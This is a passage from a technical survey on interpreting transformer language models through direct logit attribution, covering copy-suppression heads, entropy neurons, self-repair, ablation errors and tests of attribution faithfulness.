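After "All's fair in love and", early parts of GPT-2 Small predict a second "love". McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found an attention head that counteracts such predictions. It is head 7 of layer 10, the second-to-last layer, since layers are numbered from zero. When the stream at the last position predicts a word that already occurs in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that word's logit. Here, this makes "war" more likely.

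In the head's weights, both steps hold for most of the vocabulary. For 95.7% of tokens, when the residual stream predicts a token, the head's attention score is highest for that same token. For 84.7% of tokens, attending to a token puts it among the ten whose logits the head lowers most.

They then measured how much of the head's behaviour this mechanism explains on ordinary web text. They built a reduced version of the head that attends only to the 5% of earlier tokens the model most strongly predicts, and only lowers the logits of those tokens. This version kept 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the output distribution. Most of the head's influence on the loss comes from its direct effect on the logits, so DLA is suitable for studying it.

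This head is one of the two that lower the logit of the correct name in the "John and Mary" task. It reduces the model's loss on general text, although it looks like a mistake on a DLA chart. It also raises the entropy of the output (how widely the probability is spread) more than any other head does. McDougall and colleagues don't know whether the head developed to limit overconfidence or to correct copying by earlier layers.

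GPT-2 has a head that lowers the logit of whichever earlier token the model is about to repeat. GPT-2 Medium has similar heads, and Pythia has weaker ones. Newer models have heads with a related function. In the labelling task that Gao and Gao studied, about two dozen heads lower the logit of the label that appeared most recently, rather than the token the model is about to repeat. Removing these heads nearly tripled the margin but left the model biased towards that label. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studied questions where a model has to list several correct answers one after another. Attention in the deeper layers lowered the logits of answers the model had already given.

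### Neurons that promote or suppress sets of tokens

Because a neuron's output vector $o_k$ is fixed, we can calculate $w_t\cdot o_k$ for every token in the vocabulary without running the model.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) examined these numbers in five copies of GPT-2 Medium trained from different random starting points. Some neurons strongly promote a small set of related tokens, such as the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. Others suppress a set, such as all tokens containing an opening parenthesis. A few divide the whole vocabulary, for example by promoting tokens that begin with a space and suppressing the rest.

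Promoting neurons become more common from about the middle of the model onwards, but at the very end suppressing neurons suddenly outnumber them. The pattern was nearly the same in all five copies, and it also appeared in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Neurons that suppress years are far more active when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain, and that many promoting and suppressing neurons together give a better estimate than any one of them. A negative DLA score from a suppressing neuron is therefore poor evidence that the context made a year unlikely.

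In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found the same order in Microsoft's Phi models, where promoting and suppressing neurons are both several times as common as in GPT-2. Promoting neurons peaked at about 85% of the depth, and suppressing neurons were densest in the final layers. Lad and colleagues call this last stage "residual sharpening", but in some Pythia models the final layers make the prediction less sharp, as shown by a rise in the entropy of the logit-lens reading.

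In the gated neurons of many current models, the activation can be positive or negative, so the same neuron can promote a set of tokens on one prompt and suppress them on another. This means we can't classify these neurons by their output vectors alone, which is how Gurnee and colleagues classified neurons in GPT-2. DLA still works because it includes the activation.

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) instead compares the direction a neuron reads with the direction it writes. Neurons that write in the opposite direction to the one they read appear in later layers, which fits the older finding of suppression in late layers. But some late neurons write in the same direction they read and seem to reinforce existing predictions. The paper leaves ablation tests of these roles to future work.

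*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found both promoting and suppressing neurons in models that run the same block of layers several times. In most of these models, the neurons tend to be in the layers after the loop, which run only once. This supports the idea that they help prepare the output.

### Word frequency

In GPT-2, the final LayerNorm's bias adds a fixed amount, $u_t\cdot\beta$, to each logit. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023, *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*) found that this amount largely follows word frequency. In GPT-2 Small, its rank correlation with frequency in the training text was 0.78. They then removed the bias and measured how far the model's average prediction was from the actual word frequencies. The table gives this distance as a KL divergence.

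| Model | With the bias | Without the bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The bias matters a great deal in the smallest model and very little in the two largest. In GPT-2 Large, halving the bias made generated text slightly more varied and raised perplexity only from 12.7 to 12.9. Models with RMSNorm have no such bias, so they must adjust for word frequency elsewhere.

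Language models may adjust for token frequency through a few entries in the residual stream that take extreme values on most inputs. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that these entries favour frequent tokens in the last layer. In all but two of the models studied, the last layer had many more of them than earlier layers. Models thus generally seem to adjust for frequency near the output, though they don't all do it the way GPT-2 Small does.

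Individual neurons also adjust the prediction for token frequency. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, looked for such neurons in the last MLP of Pythia-410M. They ablated one neuron at a time, then restored the part of the logits that varies with log token frequency. If restoring that part undid much of the ablation's effect, the neuron affected the prediction largely by changing that part.

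One of these neurons, number 417, lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones, yet the model's output moves closer to the overall token frequencies when the neuron is more active. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants. From the neuron's DLA scores alone, we would probably conclude that it moves the output away from the token frequencies.

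### Entropy neurons

Some neurons in the last MLP strongly affect the prediction even though they barely favour any token over another. Gurnee and colleagues found one in GPT-2 Medium, which they called an entropy neuron. Its effects on different tokens' logits varied less than those of any other neuron, but its weights were among the largest in the model. Training penalises large weights, so the neuron presumably does something useful. When the researchers increased its activation, the divisor of the final normalisation rose sharply and the output became less certain, but the rank of the correct token hardly changed.

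The unembedding of GPT-2 Small barely reads about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional residual stream. Stolfo and colleagues found that the six entropy neurons they selected write almost exclusively along these directions.

Writing in an ignored direction still makes the final state longer. Let $r_0$ be the final state without the neuron, $\sigma_0$ its divisor and $z^0$ the resulting logits. If the neuron adds a vector $n$ that the unembedding doesn't read, then the difference between any two logits becomes

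$$z_t-z_s=\frac{(w_t-w_s)\cdot(r_0+n)}{\sigma}=\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma}\left(z^0_t-z^0_s\right).$$

Every logit difference shrinks by the same factor, so the order of the tokens stays the same. The softmax then spreads the probability more evenly, as it does at a higher temperature setting.

In the toy model with final state $(4,4)$, the MLP writes $(0,3)$ and works in this way. If we centre the unembedding, as Stolfo and colleagues do, the toy rows become $(1,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, which all have zero in the second coordinate. The table shows the effect of removing the MLP, with entropy in nats.

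| Toy model | Divisor | "Paris" minus "London" | Probability of "Paris" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4 | 1 | 66.5% | 0.83 |
| MLP removed, divisor frozen | 4 | 1 | 66.5% | 0.83 |
| MLP removed, divisor recomputed | 2.92 | 1.37 | 75.9% | 0.67 |

The MLP therefore lowers the probability of "Paris" by more than nine percentage points, entirely through the scale.

Stolfo and colleagues made the same comparison in real models. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average over web text and measured the absolute change in the model's loss, once with the divisor recomputed and once with it frozen. In GPT-2 Small, the two changes did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For the entropy neurons, the change was much smaller when the divisor was frozen, and for some of them it almost disappeared.

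The share of the effect that passes through the scale is one minus the ratio of the frozen change to the recomputed change. This share would be 100% for the toy MLP. For entropy neurons, it was about 80% in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B. The mechanism therefore isn't specific to GPT-2, but in some models it accounts for less than half of these neurons' effect.

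One reason for the variation may be dropout, a training technique that randomly sets activations to zero. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M and found that the unembedding gave even less weight to its weakest directions in the version trained with dropout.

Entropy neurons reduce a model's confidence, for example on repeated text. When a passage of 100 random tokens from web text appears twice in a row, GPT-2 Small becomes very confident during the second copy, and the activation of neuron 2378 in its last layer rises. Limiting that activation to its average from the first copy reduced the entropy of the output by up to 70%, and by up to 20% with shorter repeated phrases from natural text. The neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. The LayerNorm-free models of Baroni and colleagues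 lack this protection.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested whether entropy neurons explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. It selected the neurons by their weights and found largely the same ones, with similar weights, in the base and chat models. The paper concludes that entropy neurons can't explain the difference. That conclusion is too strong, because further training could change how active a neuron is while barely changing its output weights.

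### Late changes in newer models

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) argue that early layers produce guesses that later layers refine. They applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. After Pythia's first layer, the lens's top-ranked token was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with 33% for the final predictions. Later layers replaced about 80% of those early top-ranked tokens.

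The early guesses may come partly from the tuned lens's fixed vector, which can favour common tokens by itself. However, Gupta and colleagues say that further tests of the lens support their interpretation.

An experiment that doesn't use the lens gives firmer evidence that models choose between answers in late layers. Gupta and colleagues took the state from a prompt about sentiment and inserted it while Pythia was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with A, B, C or D when they inserted the state in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it in a later one. The state in the later layer therefore already determined which set of answers the model would choose from. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) similarly found that layers in the second half of a model mainly refine the current prediction and have less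 influence on later tokens.

Lad and colleagues deleted or swapped layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models. They found that removing middle layers had little effect, while removing the final layer did serious damage. Swapping the last two layers also severely damaged Pythia's predictions, but GPT-2's stayed largely the same.

Deleting the last block gives the same output as a logit-lens reading just before it. If that output is a poor prediction, the last block could have an important effect on which token is predicted, or it could merely convert the state into coordinates the unembedding can decode. Applying a tuned lens at the same depth would help distinguish the two.

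Components in the last layers can also suppress the right answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) examined models that count characters. In Qwen2.5-3B, the attention heads of the last layer reduced the probability of the correct count by about 9%, the last MLP by 8% and the MLP before it by 4%. In a LLaMA model, the last MLP caused nearly all of the suppression, reducing the probability by about 7.5%.

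*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) looked for a similar effect but did not find it. Patching the whole residual stream had suggested that something in layers 28 to 35 suppressed the correct answer. When the researchers patched each MLP's output separately, none had a comparably large effect, and the MLPs mostly reinforced what attention had written. The researchers could not rule out that the final normalisation had produced the apparent suppression.

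These results support the older finding that late layers often suppress tokens, but they contradict any general rule that the last MLP does the suppressing or that suppression improves the answer.

### Reading a DLA chart of the last block

A DLA chart of the last block is good at showing which tokens' logits each head and neuron raises on a given prompt. It leaves out only each component's effect on the divisor in the final normalization and, for heads, any effect through the last MLP.

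The chart can't show changes in confidence that come from the scale. An analyst can find these by calculating how much the divisor would change without each neuron. A neuron that noticeably changes the divisor but scores close to zero on all the important logit differences is probably an entropy neuron.

The choice of foil can also hide suppression, since a neuron that lowers all years equally contributes nothing to the difference between "1970" and "1980". We also can't tell from a negative bar whether a component makes the model worse. It took measurements on a wide range of text to show that GPT-2's copy-suppressing head helps the model overall.

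## When does a large direct contribution fail to show a cause?

When a component has a large DLA score, it is tempting to conclude that the prediction depends on it. The obvious check is to remove the component, run the later layers again and see how far the logit falls. If we keep the divisor of the final normalisation fixed, the fall is

$$z_t-z_t'=\mathrm{DLA}_{i,t}+\sum_{j>i}\left(\mathrm{DLA}_{j,t}-\mathrm{DLA}'_{j,t}\right),$$

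where the primes mark values from the run without component $i$, and the sum covers the components that come after it. The score predicts the fall only if this sum is close to zero. The table shows three ways in which it can fail, for a single head and the layers after it.

| Case | Head's DLA | Later layers' DLA, head present | Later layers' DLA, head removed | Fall in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
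| No response | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Erasure | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Indirect influence | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

McGrath and colleagues use a similar toy model to distinguish erasure from self-repair. In both cases, removing the head leaves the output unchanged. In erasure, later layers cancel the head's contribution before it reaches the readout. In self-repair, the contribution reaches the readout, and later layers would replace it only if it were missing. A DLA chart includes the −2 that later layers write in erasure, but it can't show the replacement in self-repair unless the head has been removed.

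### Heads that erase another head's output

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of erasure in GELU-4L, a small model with four layers. To follow a head's output $b$ through the model, they measured how much of it was present in the residual stream $a$ at each depth:

$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{b\cdot b}.$$

On 300 random samples of the model's training text, the ratio for head 2 of layer 0 (counting from zero) rose to about 1 when the head wrote its output and stayed there through layer 1. It fell almost to zero after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction and together removed a median of 90.7% of the early head's output.

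Janiak and colleagues tested whether the six heads wrote opposing vectors in response to the early head or independently of it. They subtracted the early head's output from the input that the six heads use for their value vectors. The share of the early head's output that survived layer 2's attention rose from 0.12 to 0.91, so most of the erasure was a response to what the early head had written.

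They then applied DLA to the logit difference between the model's two most likely tokens. They counted only the part of the six heads' output that depended on the early head, and on average it cancelled 61% of the early head's score. This is less than 90.7%, presumably because the six heads' response was not exactly parallel to the vector they were erasing, and the non-parallel part also affected the logits.

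Four prompts show how DLA can mislead in this situation. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than its logit for "top", and DLA attributes a substantial part of this difference to the early head. But when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its DLA score barely changed, so the head was not responding to the cupboard or to the word "top". They got the same result for "State" after "I went to university at Michigan", and for two other prompts. The scores of the other heads they tested changed greatly, as expected of heads that use the prompt.

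Janiak and colleagues deliberately chose bad cases, using tokens whose unembedding rows align with the early head's usual output. The test also shows only that the head promotes "bottom" whatever the context, and a constant contribution could still affect the prediction. The erasure result makes this unlikely. They recommend averaging DLA over prompts with different correct answers, which cancels such constant scores, and adding activation patching.

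Milder erasure seems common in larger models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what adjacent layers wrote on about 100,000 tokens, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the similarity between adjacent layers averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. If two layers write vectors of equal length, a similarity of −0.2 means the later layer removes a fifth of what the earlier one wrote.

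Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of one layer's output and found that the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion. They measured whole vectors, so we can't determine from their results how much of a token's score the correction removes. They did not find this pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. Much of the research on DLA uses GPT-2, so that research may understate the problem in other models.

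### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The best-known example of self-repair comes from the "John and Mary" task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified a circuit, meaning a set of components responsible for the behaviour, with 26 attention heads. Its main steps are:

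1. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where.
2. At the last position, four heads in layers 7 and 8 read this record and steer later heads away from "John".
3. Three heads in layers 9 and 10, called name movers, attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

The logit difference between the two names averages 3.56, and the name movers have the largest positive direct effects on it. Wang and colleagues count paths through later MLPs as direct, but not paths through other heads. They removed the name movers by replacing those heads' outputs with averages over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They called the eight strongest of these heads backup name movers. Four of the eight had already behaved much like name movers in the intact model.

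We would think the name movers nearly indispensable if we looked only at DLA, and hardly important if we looked only at this ablation. Wang and colleagues therefore test whether a circuit is complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking that the two still behave alike. A circuit that omits the backup heads fails this test when the name movers are removed. Their own circuit passed the simpler versions of the test, but in a targeted search they found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09 logits.

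Researchers suspected that dropout had trained one model to compensate for missing parts. But McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout, and named it the Hydra effect. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed.

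Later MLPs also compensated. Some had been lowering the answer's logit, and they lowered it less once the attention layer no longer raised it. For ablations in the middle of the model, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The MLPs' share of the response grew with the depth of the ablated layer, and for layer 23 of 32 they accounted for almost all of it.

McGrath and colleagues ask whether we should attribute the answer to the ablated layer or to the circuits that compensate for its loss. In the intact model, the name movers do most of the copying, so it seems reasonable to say that they cause the prediction even if the model would make the same prediction without them. DLA is then a better guide to what happened than ablation, which shows what would have happened without the name movers. This argument doesn't apply to erasure, where the contribution has largely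 disappeared before the readout.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Both of those studies used narrow tasks, and McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda instead replaced one head at a time on general text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

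On the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most, many heads in the later layers of several models showed partial self-repair. The amount varied greatly from token to token, so one can't correct direct logit attribution (DLA) by multiplying every score by the same factor. For some heads in Pythia-410M with sizeable contributions, the contribution had no clear relation to the effect of replacing the head, and replacing it sometimes even raised the logit.

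Part of this compensation comes from the final normalisation, not from later layers. The change in the normalisation's divisor was roughly estimated to offset about 30% of a head's direct contribution, on average across many layers. The paper also describes this figure as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. The exact direct effect already includes the rescaling caused by the head's own vector.

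Much of the rest came from a few neurons that had been partly erasing the head's contribution and erased less once that contribution was gone. For one head in Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP made up for at least 10% of the head's contribution in more than 40% of cases. The neurons involved change with the prompt, and for a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive in more than 16% of cases.

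Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair makes sense if the stream holds a rough guess that each layer improves. A later head would then do a job only if no earlier head had already done it. To support this, they gave the backup name movers the input that the name movers normally receive, and the backups began to copy names. However, the heads that match repeated patterns in text don't seem to have such backups, so this can't be a general account of how layers work.

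Rushing and Nanda also argue that partial repair need not prevent researchers from finding the important components. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they will often still rank highest even when their measured effects have large errors.

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model with the design of GPT-2 small and divided it into 46,080 components, each a neuron or one dimension of an attention head. Removing the 4, 16 or 64 components with the highest contributions lowered the predicted token's logit by only 42–50% of what those contributions implied. Some of that shortfall comes from the normalisation, because the measure was a raw logit. But removing the top 128 changed nearly every prediction, while removing 128 at random changed at most 5%. The scores were thus a good guide to which components mattered as a group, but they overstated how much removing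 those components would lower the logit.

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) got a weaker result with a classifier that detects prompt injection, the hiding of malicious instructions in text. They removed the six heads whose outputs pointed most strongly towards one of the two possible answers. The F1 score, a measure of detection accuracy, fell by only 0.009 to 0.015 from about 0.91. They suspect that other heads compensated, but didn't test this.

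### Influence through other components

A low DLA score can be just as misleading. In the "John and Mary" circuit, the four heads in layers 7 and 8 act mainly by changing the name movers' queries, which determine where the name movers attend. When Wang and colleagues replaced the signal along this path, the name movers attended more to "John", and the logit difference fell considerably. The heads that detect the repeated name do so at the second "John", so they have no direct effect on the final prediction.

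Yet these heads help to explain the model's errors. If the circuit works by avoiding repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When they mentioned "John" a third time instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They admit that one could have found such examples without knowing the circuit, but one would not have thought of them from a DLA chart of the name movers.

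Oskin's experiments show the same dependence by searching for small sets of components that could produce the predicted token with every other neuron and attention dimension at the last position set to zero. The median set had eight components, but the eight components with the highest direct contributions reproduced the token in only 7% of cases. The search identified components that had lost their input and restored the components that supplied it, which a ranking by direct contribution can easily miss. Often more than one set worked, so any one set may not be the only explanation of a prediction.

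### When the direct effect is enough

One can reply that none of this counts against DLA, because it measures a direct effect and was never meant to measure a total effect. Identifying which components added the vectors that produced a logit requires no intervention.

This defence of the definition is correct. But in GELU-4L, the calculation subtracts the early head's vector from the final state and leaves in place the negative copy that the six later heads wrote. The model would not produce that state by itself, because without the early head the six later heads would have little to erase. The direct effect correctly measures the result of this subtraction, but few people would want to know it. We could add the early head's score to those of the later heads that erase its output, but identifying these heads takes an intervention.

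The problem shrinks towards the end of the model because fewer layers remain to respond. In Oskin's model, a vector written before the second layer kept only about a tenth of its direction at the readout, while one written in the last third kept up to eight tenths. Patrawala and colleagues found the strongest corrections in the first two-thirds of the layers. In Chinchilla, DLA and ablation agreed well only in the late layers.

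The improvement is not steady, though. Rushing and Nanda found considerable self-repair in later layers, where heads have direct contributions large enough to need repairing. A large direct contribution is therefore not guaranteed to show a cause, even in the last third of a model. Only the last MLP has no later layer to compensate for its loss.

DLA can still help in choosing which earlier components to test. Li and colleagues prove that if, on every comparison, the effect of removing a set of heads differs from the sum of its direct contributions by at most $\varepsilon$, then predictions of that effect from DLA are wrong by at most $\varepsilon$. This bound nearly restates its assumption, and they stress that nothing about the residual stream guarantees a small $\varepsilon$.

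In the symbol-count experiment on Pythia-410M, removing the one to twelve selected heads eliminated 65.5–91.6% of the effect. For one ordering of the symbols, a single head accounted for about 91%. The result is encouraging but isn't a demanding test of DLA, because the shortlist based on direct contributions kept 192 of the model's 384 heads.

### Finding retrieval heads by what they write

Gema, Alex and Minervini (July 2026) make a stronger case for direct contributions in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*. They looked for heads that find information in a long text when the answer requires more than copying. For instance, a model might have to answer "Yuki" after reading a passage that links Yuki to the Eiffel Tower. A head that attends strongly to "Eiffel Tower" may write nothing that favours "Yuki", so choosing heads by attention weights alone can select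 the wrong ones.

Their method splits each head's contribution to the answer's logit by source position, like the DLA split described earlier but without normalisation. The score is the contribution from the relevant passage minus the contribution from all other positions, with the latter scaled down to the length of the passage. They then replaced the queries of the 50 highest-scoring heads with average queries, so that the queries no longer adapted each head's attention to the prompt.

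In Qwen3-8B, intervening on the selected heads reduced ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, from 0.401 to 0.000. With random heads, it stayed between 0.358 and 0.402. Intervening on the selected heads left the model's arithmetic and its recall of facts from training intact, so the model does not need those heads for every task.

Gema and colleagues repeated the experiment with the lowest-scoring heads to check whether removing any heads that favour the answer would have this effect. By their account, these heads contribute just as strongly to the answer, but from positions outside the passage. Performance stayed near the baseline. If their account is right, a large contribution is not enough to show that a head matters for retrieval, and we also need to know where the contribution comes from.

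But a head can also get a very low score by reading the passage and lowering the answer's logit, as copy-suppressing heads do. This may be the more likely explanation. For a 20-token passage in a 3,000-token text, the method multiplies the contribution from elsewhere by about 0.007. To score −0.1, a head would have to contribute about 15 logits from outside the passage, or lower the answer's logit by only 0.1 from inside it. If many of the lowest-scoring heads suppress the answer, we wouldn't expect removing them to harm retrieval, and the comparison provides little evidence about the role of position.

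The high-scoring heads also matter more as a group than individually. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by activation patching, the top ten shared only two heads with the top ten by logit contribution in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B. They therefore describe the selected heads as a collectively important circuit. A high logit contribution is not good evidence that the answer depends on that particular head.

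### Ablations that do not isolate a head

When DLA and ablation disagree, the ablation may have been implemented incorrectly. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes an error found in existing code for GPT-2 small. Removing one of a layer's 12 heads requires setting that head's 64 numbers to zero before the layer multiplies the heads' joined results by the output matrix. The faulty code set 64 numbers to zero after this multiplication, when each number already mixed contributions from all 12 heads.

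Huang compared the two versions on a task in which the model sees four words and then has to complete a repetition of them. Across the model's 144 heads, the correlation between the effects measured by the two versions was 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001. The study doesn't establish how many published results contain this error, but the faulty version is easy to write and produces plausible numbers.

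We can use DLA to check whether the code that removes a head sets the right numbers to zero. If we remove a head in the last attention layer and hold the last MLP's output fixed, the logits should change by exactly the head's direct effect.

A correct ablation can also miss an effect if the measure can't register it. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying problems right and none of a set of arithmetic problems. Accuracy can't fall below zero, and when it is near 100%, the model can lose much of its confidence in the correct answer without changing its top token, so accuracy stays the same. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer.

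Huang used the corrected method to choose the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying problems, then tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. Four of the five were in the first two layers, where a head's influence has to pass through most of the model.

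These heads affect copying, but they may not be specific to it. Removing them also hurt performance on arithmetic, and their extra effect on copying was not reliably larger than that of random heads (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger repetition). So an ablation can show that a prediction depends on a head without showing what the head contributes to it.

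## Which methods do best in tests of faithfulness?

No method is best in every test. AttnLRP and the closely related LTP have the best record at finding the important words of a prompt in Llama models, while ALTI-Logit did best on GPT-2 in one careful comparison. For heads and neurons, attribution patching and its refinements do well, but the main comparisons don't include DLA. The rankings also depend on how researchers remove words or components, and in some tests random scores beat established methods.

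### What each test rewards

In a disruption test, researchers remove a method's highest-ranked items, such as the top 20% of the prompt's tokens, and measure how far the probability of the answer falls (sometimes called comprehensiveness). In a recovery test, they keep only those items and measure how much of the probability remains (sometimes called sufficiency). They usually repeat both tests at many cut-offs and average the results. Other tests check whether the top-ranked words match evidence known in advance, such as the subject of a verb. Circuit tests measure recovery inside the model by keeping the highest-ranked components or connections and replacing the rest.

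The disruption and recovery tests depend only on the order of the scores, so a good result doesn't mean that the scores themselves are right. In the toy model for "The key to the cabinets", LRP, ALTI-Logit and DePass all rank "key" first, "to" second and "cabinets" last. They would get identical results in both tests, although LRP's score for "key" is more than four times ALTI-Logit's.

The main danger of removing a token is that it creates an input unlike any the model saw in training. Suppose we delete "is" from "The capital of France is". The probability of "Paris" falls sharply because the text would normally continue with "is". A method that ranks "is" first would therefore do well in the disruption test, although "France" is the word that favours "Paris" over "Rome". Replacing the embedding of "is" with zeros keeps its position in the sentence but gives the model a vector that doesn't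 correspond to any token.

Repeated evidence causes the opposite error. If a prompt mentions both "France" and "French", removing either one may change little, just as self-repair can hide the importance of a head. An attribution can also score well on a recovery test because of association alone, since "capital" and "France" might be enough to make "Paris" likely, however the model used the full sentence. Tests against known evidence leave the input intact, but they depend on the assumption that the model relies on the evidence people consider correct.

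### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues tested methods on subject-verb agreement, treating the verb's subject as the known evidence for its form. They used an existing collection of natural sentences to build about 29,000 examples in which a model has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. A parser identified the subject. They applied each method to the logit difference between the two forms and checked whether it pointed to the subject, using only examples that the model got right.

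The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-ranked tokens. "Gradient" is the size of the gradient at a token's embedding, not multiplied by the embedding.

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 86.7% | 88.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% |
| LRP | 68.8% | 56.0% | 73.8% | 82.3% | 69.0% | 74.7% |
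| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 64.1% | 70.5% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 88.5% |
| Gradient | 77.5% | 55.5% | 59.2% | 57.9% | 28.3% | 27.5% |
| Gradient × input | 29.2% | 21.2% | 26.2% | 32.1% | 36.5% | 37.7% |
| Random | 8.0% | 8.0% | 27.7% | 27.7% | 24.1% | 24.1% |

AttnLRP is clearly best on Llama and ALTI-Logit on GPT-2. Gradient × input is little better than chance on GPT-2, and slightly worse on the small version. ALTI-Logit would need substantial redesign to work on BERT, an older model that fills in blanks.

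Results are mostly the same on two other measures. The first is the reciprocal of the subject's rank, and ALTI-Logit also leads on GPT-2 by this measure, scoring 0.81 on the small model against 0.71 for LRP. The second is the share of a method's positive score that falls on the subject, where LRP is slightly ahead of ALTI-Logit, 37% to 34%. AttnLRP leads on Llama by both measures.

A fourth measure counted a token as correct if its score was positive inside the subject and zero or negative outside it. Most methods did worse on this measure than random scores. The plain gradient marks every token as evidence because the size of a gradient is never negative, so its accuracy of 12.7% on Llama is presumably the subject's share of the tokens. Arras and colleagues conclude that the measure's assumption is wrong, which seems right, since words outside the subject can also support a verb form.

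The researchers don't know why the results differ so much between model families. One clue may be that ALTI-Logit gives a lot of credit to the beginning-of-text token on Llama-3.2-1B. If that token ranks in the top two, only one of those places is left for the subject.

Small errors in such a test can matter more than the choice of method. An earlier benchmark took the first subject in each sentence as the right answer, even when it belonged to another verb. ALTI-Logit's reciprocal-rank score on GPT-2 Small was about 0.60 with those labels and 0.81 with the corrected ones. Two of the five researchers behind the new test had helped develop AttnLRP, but they report that another method beats it on GPT-2, which makes the comparison more credible.

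The test still can't distinguish a wrong explanation from a faithful explanation of a model that was right for the wrong reason. In "The keys to the cabinets", both nouns are plural, so a model that relied on "cabinets" would still choose "are". A faithful method would then point to "cabinets" and get a lower score.

### Zeroing words in the prompt

Jantsch and colleagues tested LTP, their own method, by replacing the embeddings of selected tokens with zeros. They used factual statements to complete (Known 1000), questions about a passage (SQuAD) and film reviews to classify (IMDb). For SQuAD and IMDb, they zeroed only tokens in the passage or review. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Each entry is the average probability left in the recovery test minus the average left in the disruption test, so higher is better.

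| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Input × gradient | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Mean attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Last-layer attention | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Random scores get 8.6, although we might expect zero because removing a random half of the tokens is the same as keeping a random half. The difference probably arises because the curves end where the disruption test has zeroed everything and the recovery test has zeroed nothing. This end point counts for more in short prompts. If this explanation is right, input × gradient found nothing useful in the factual prompts.

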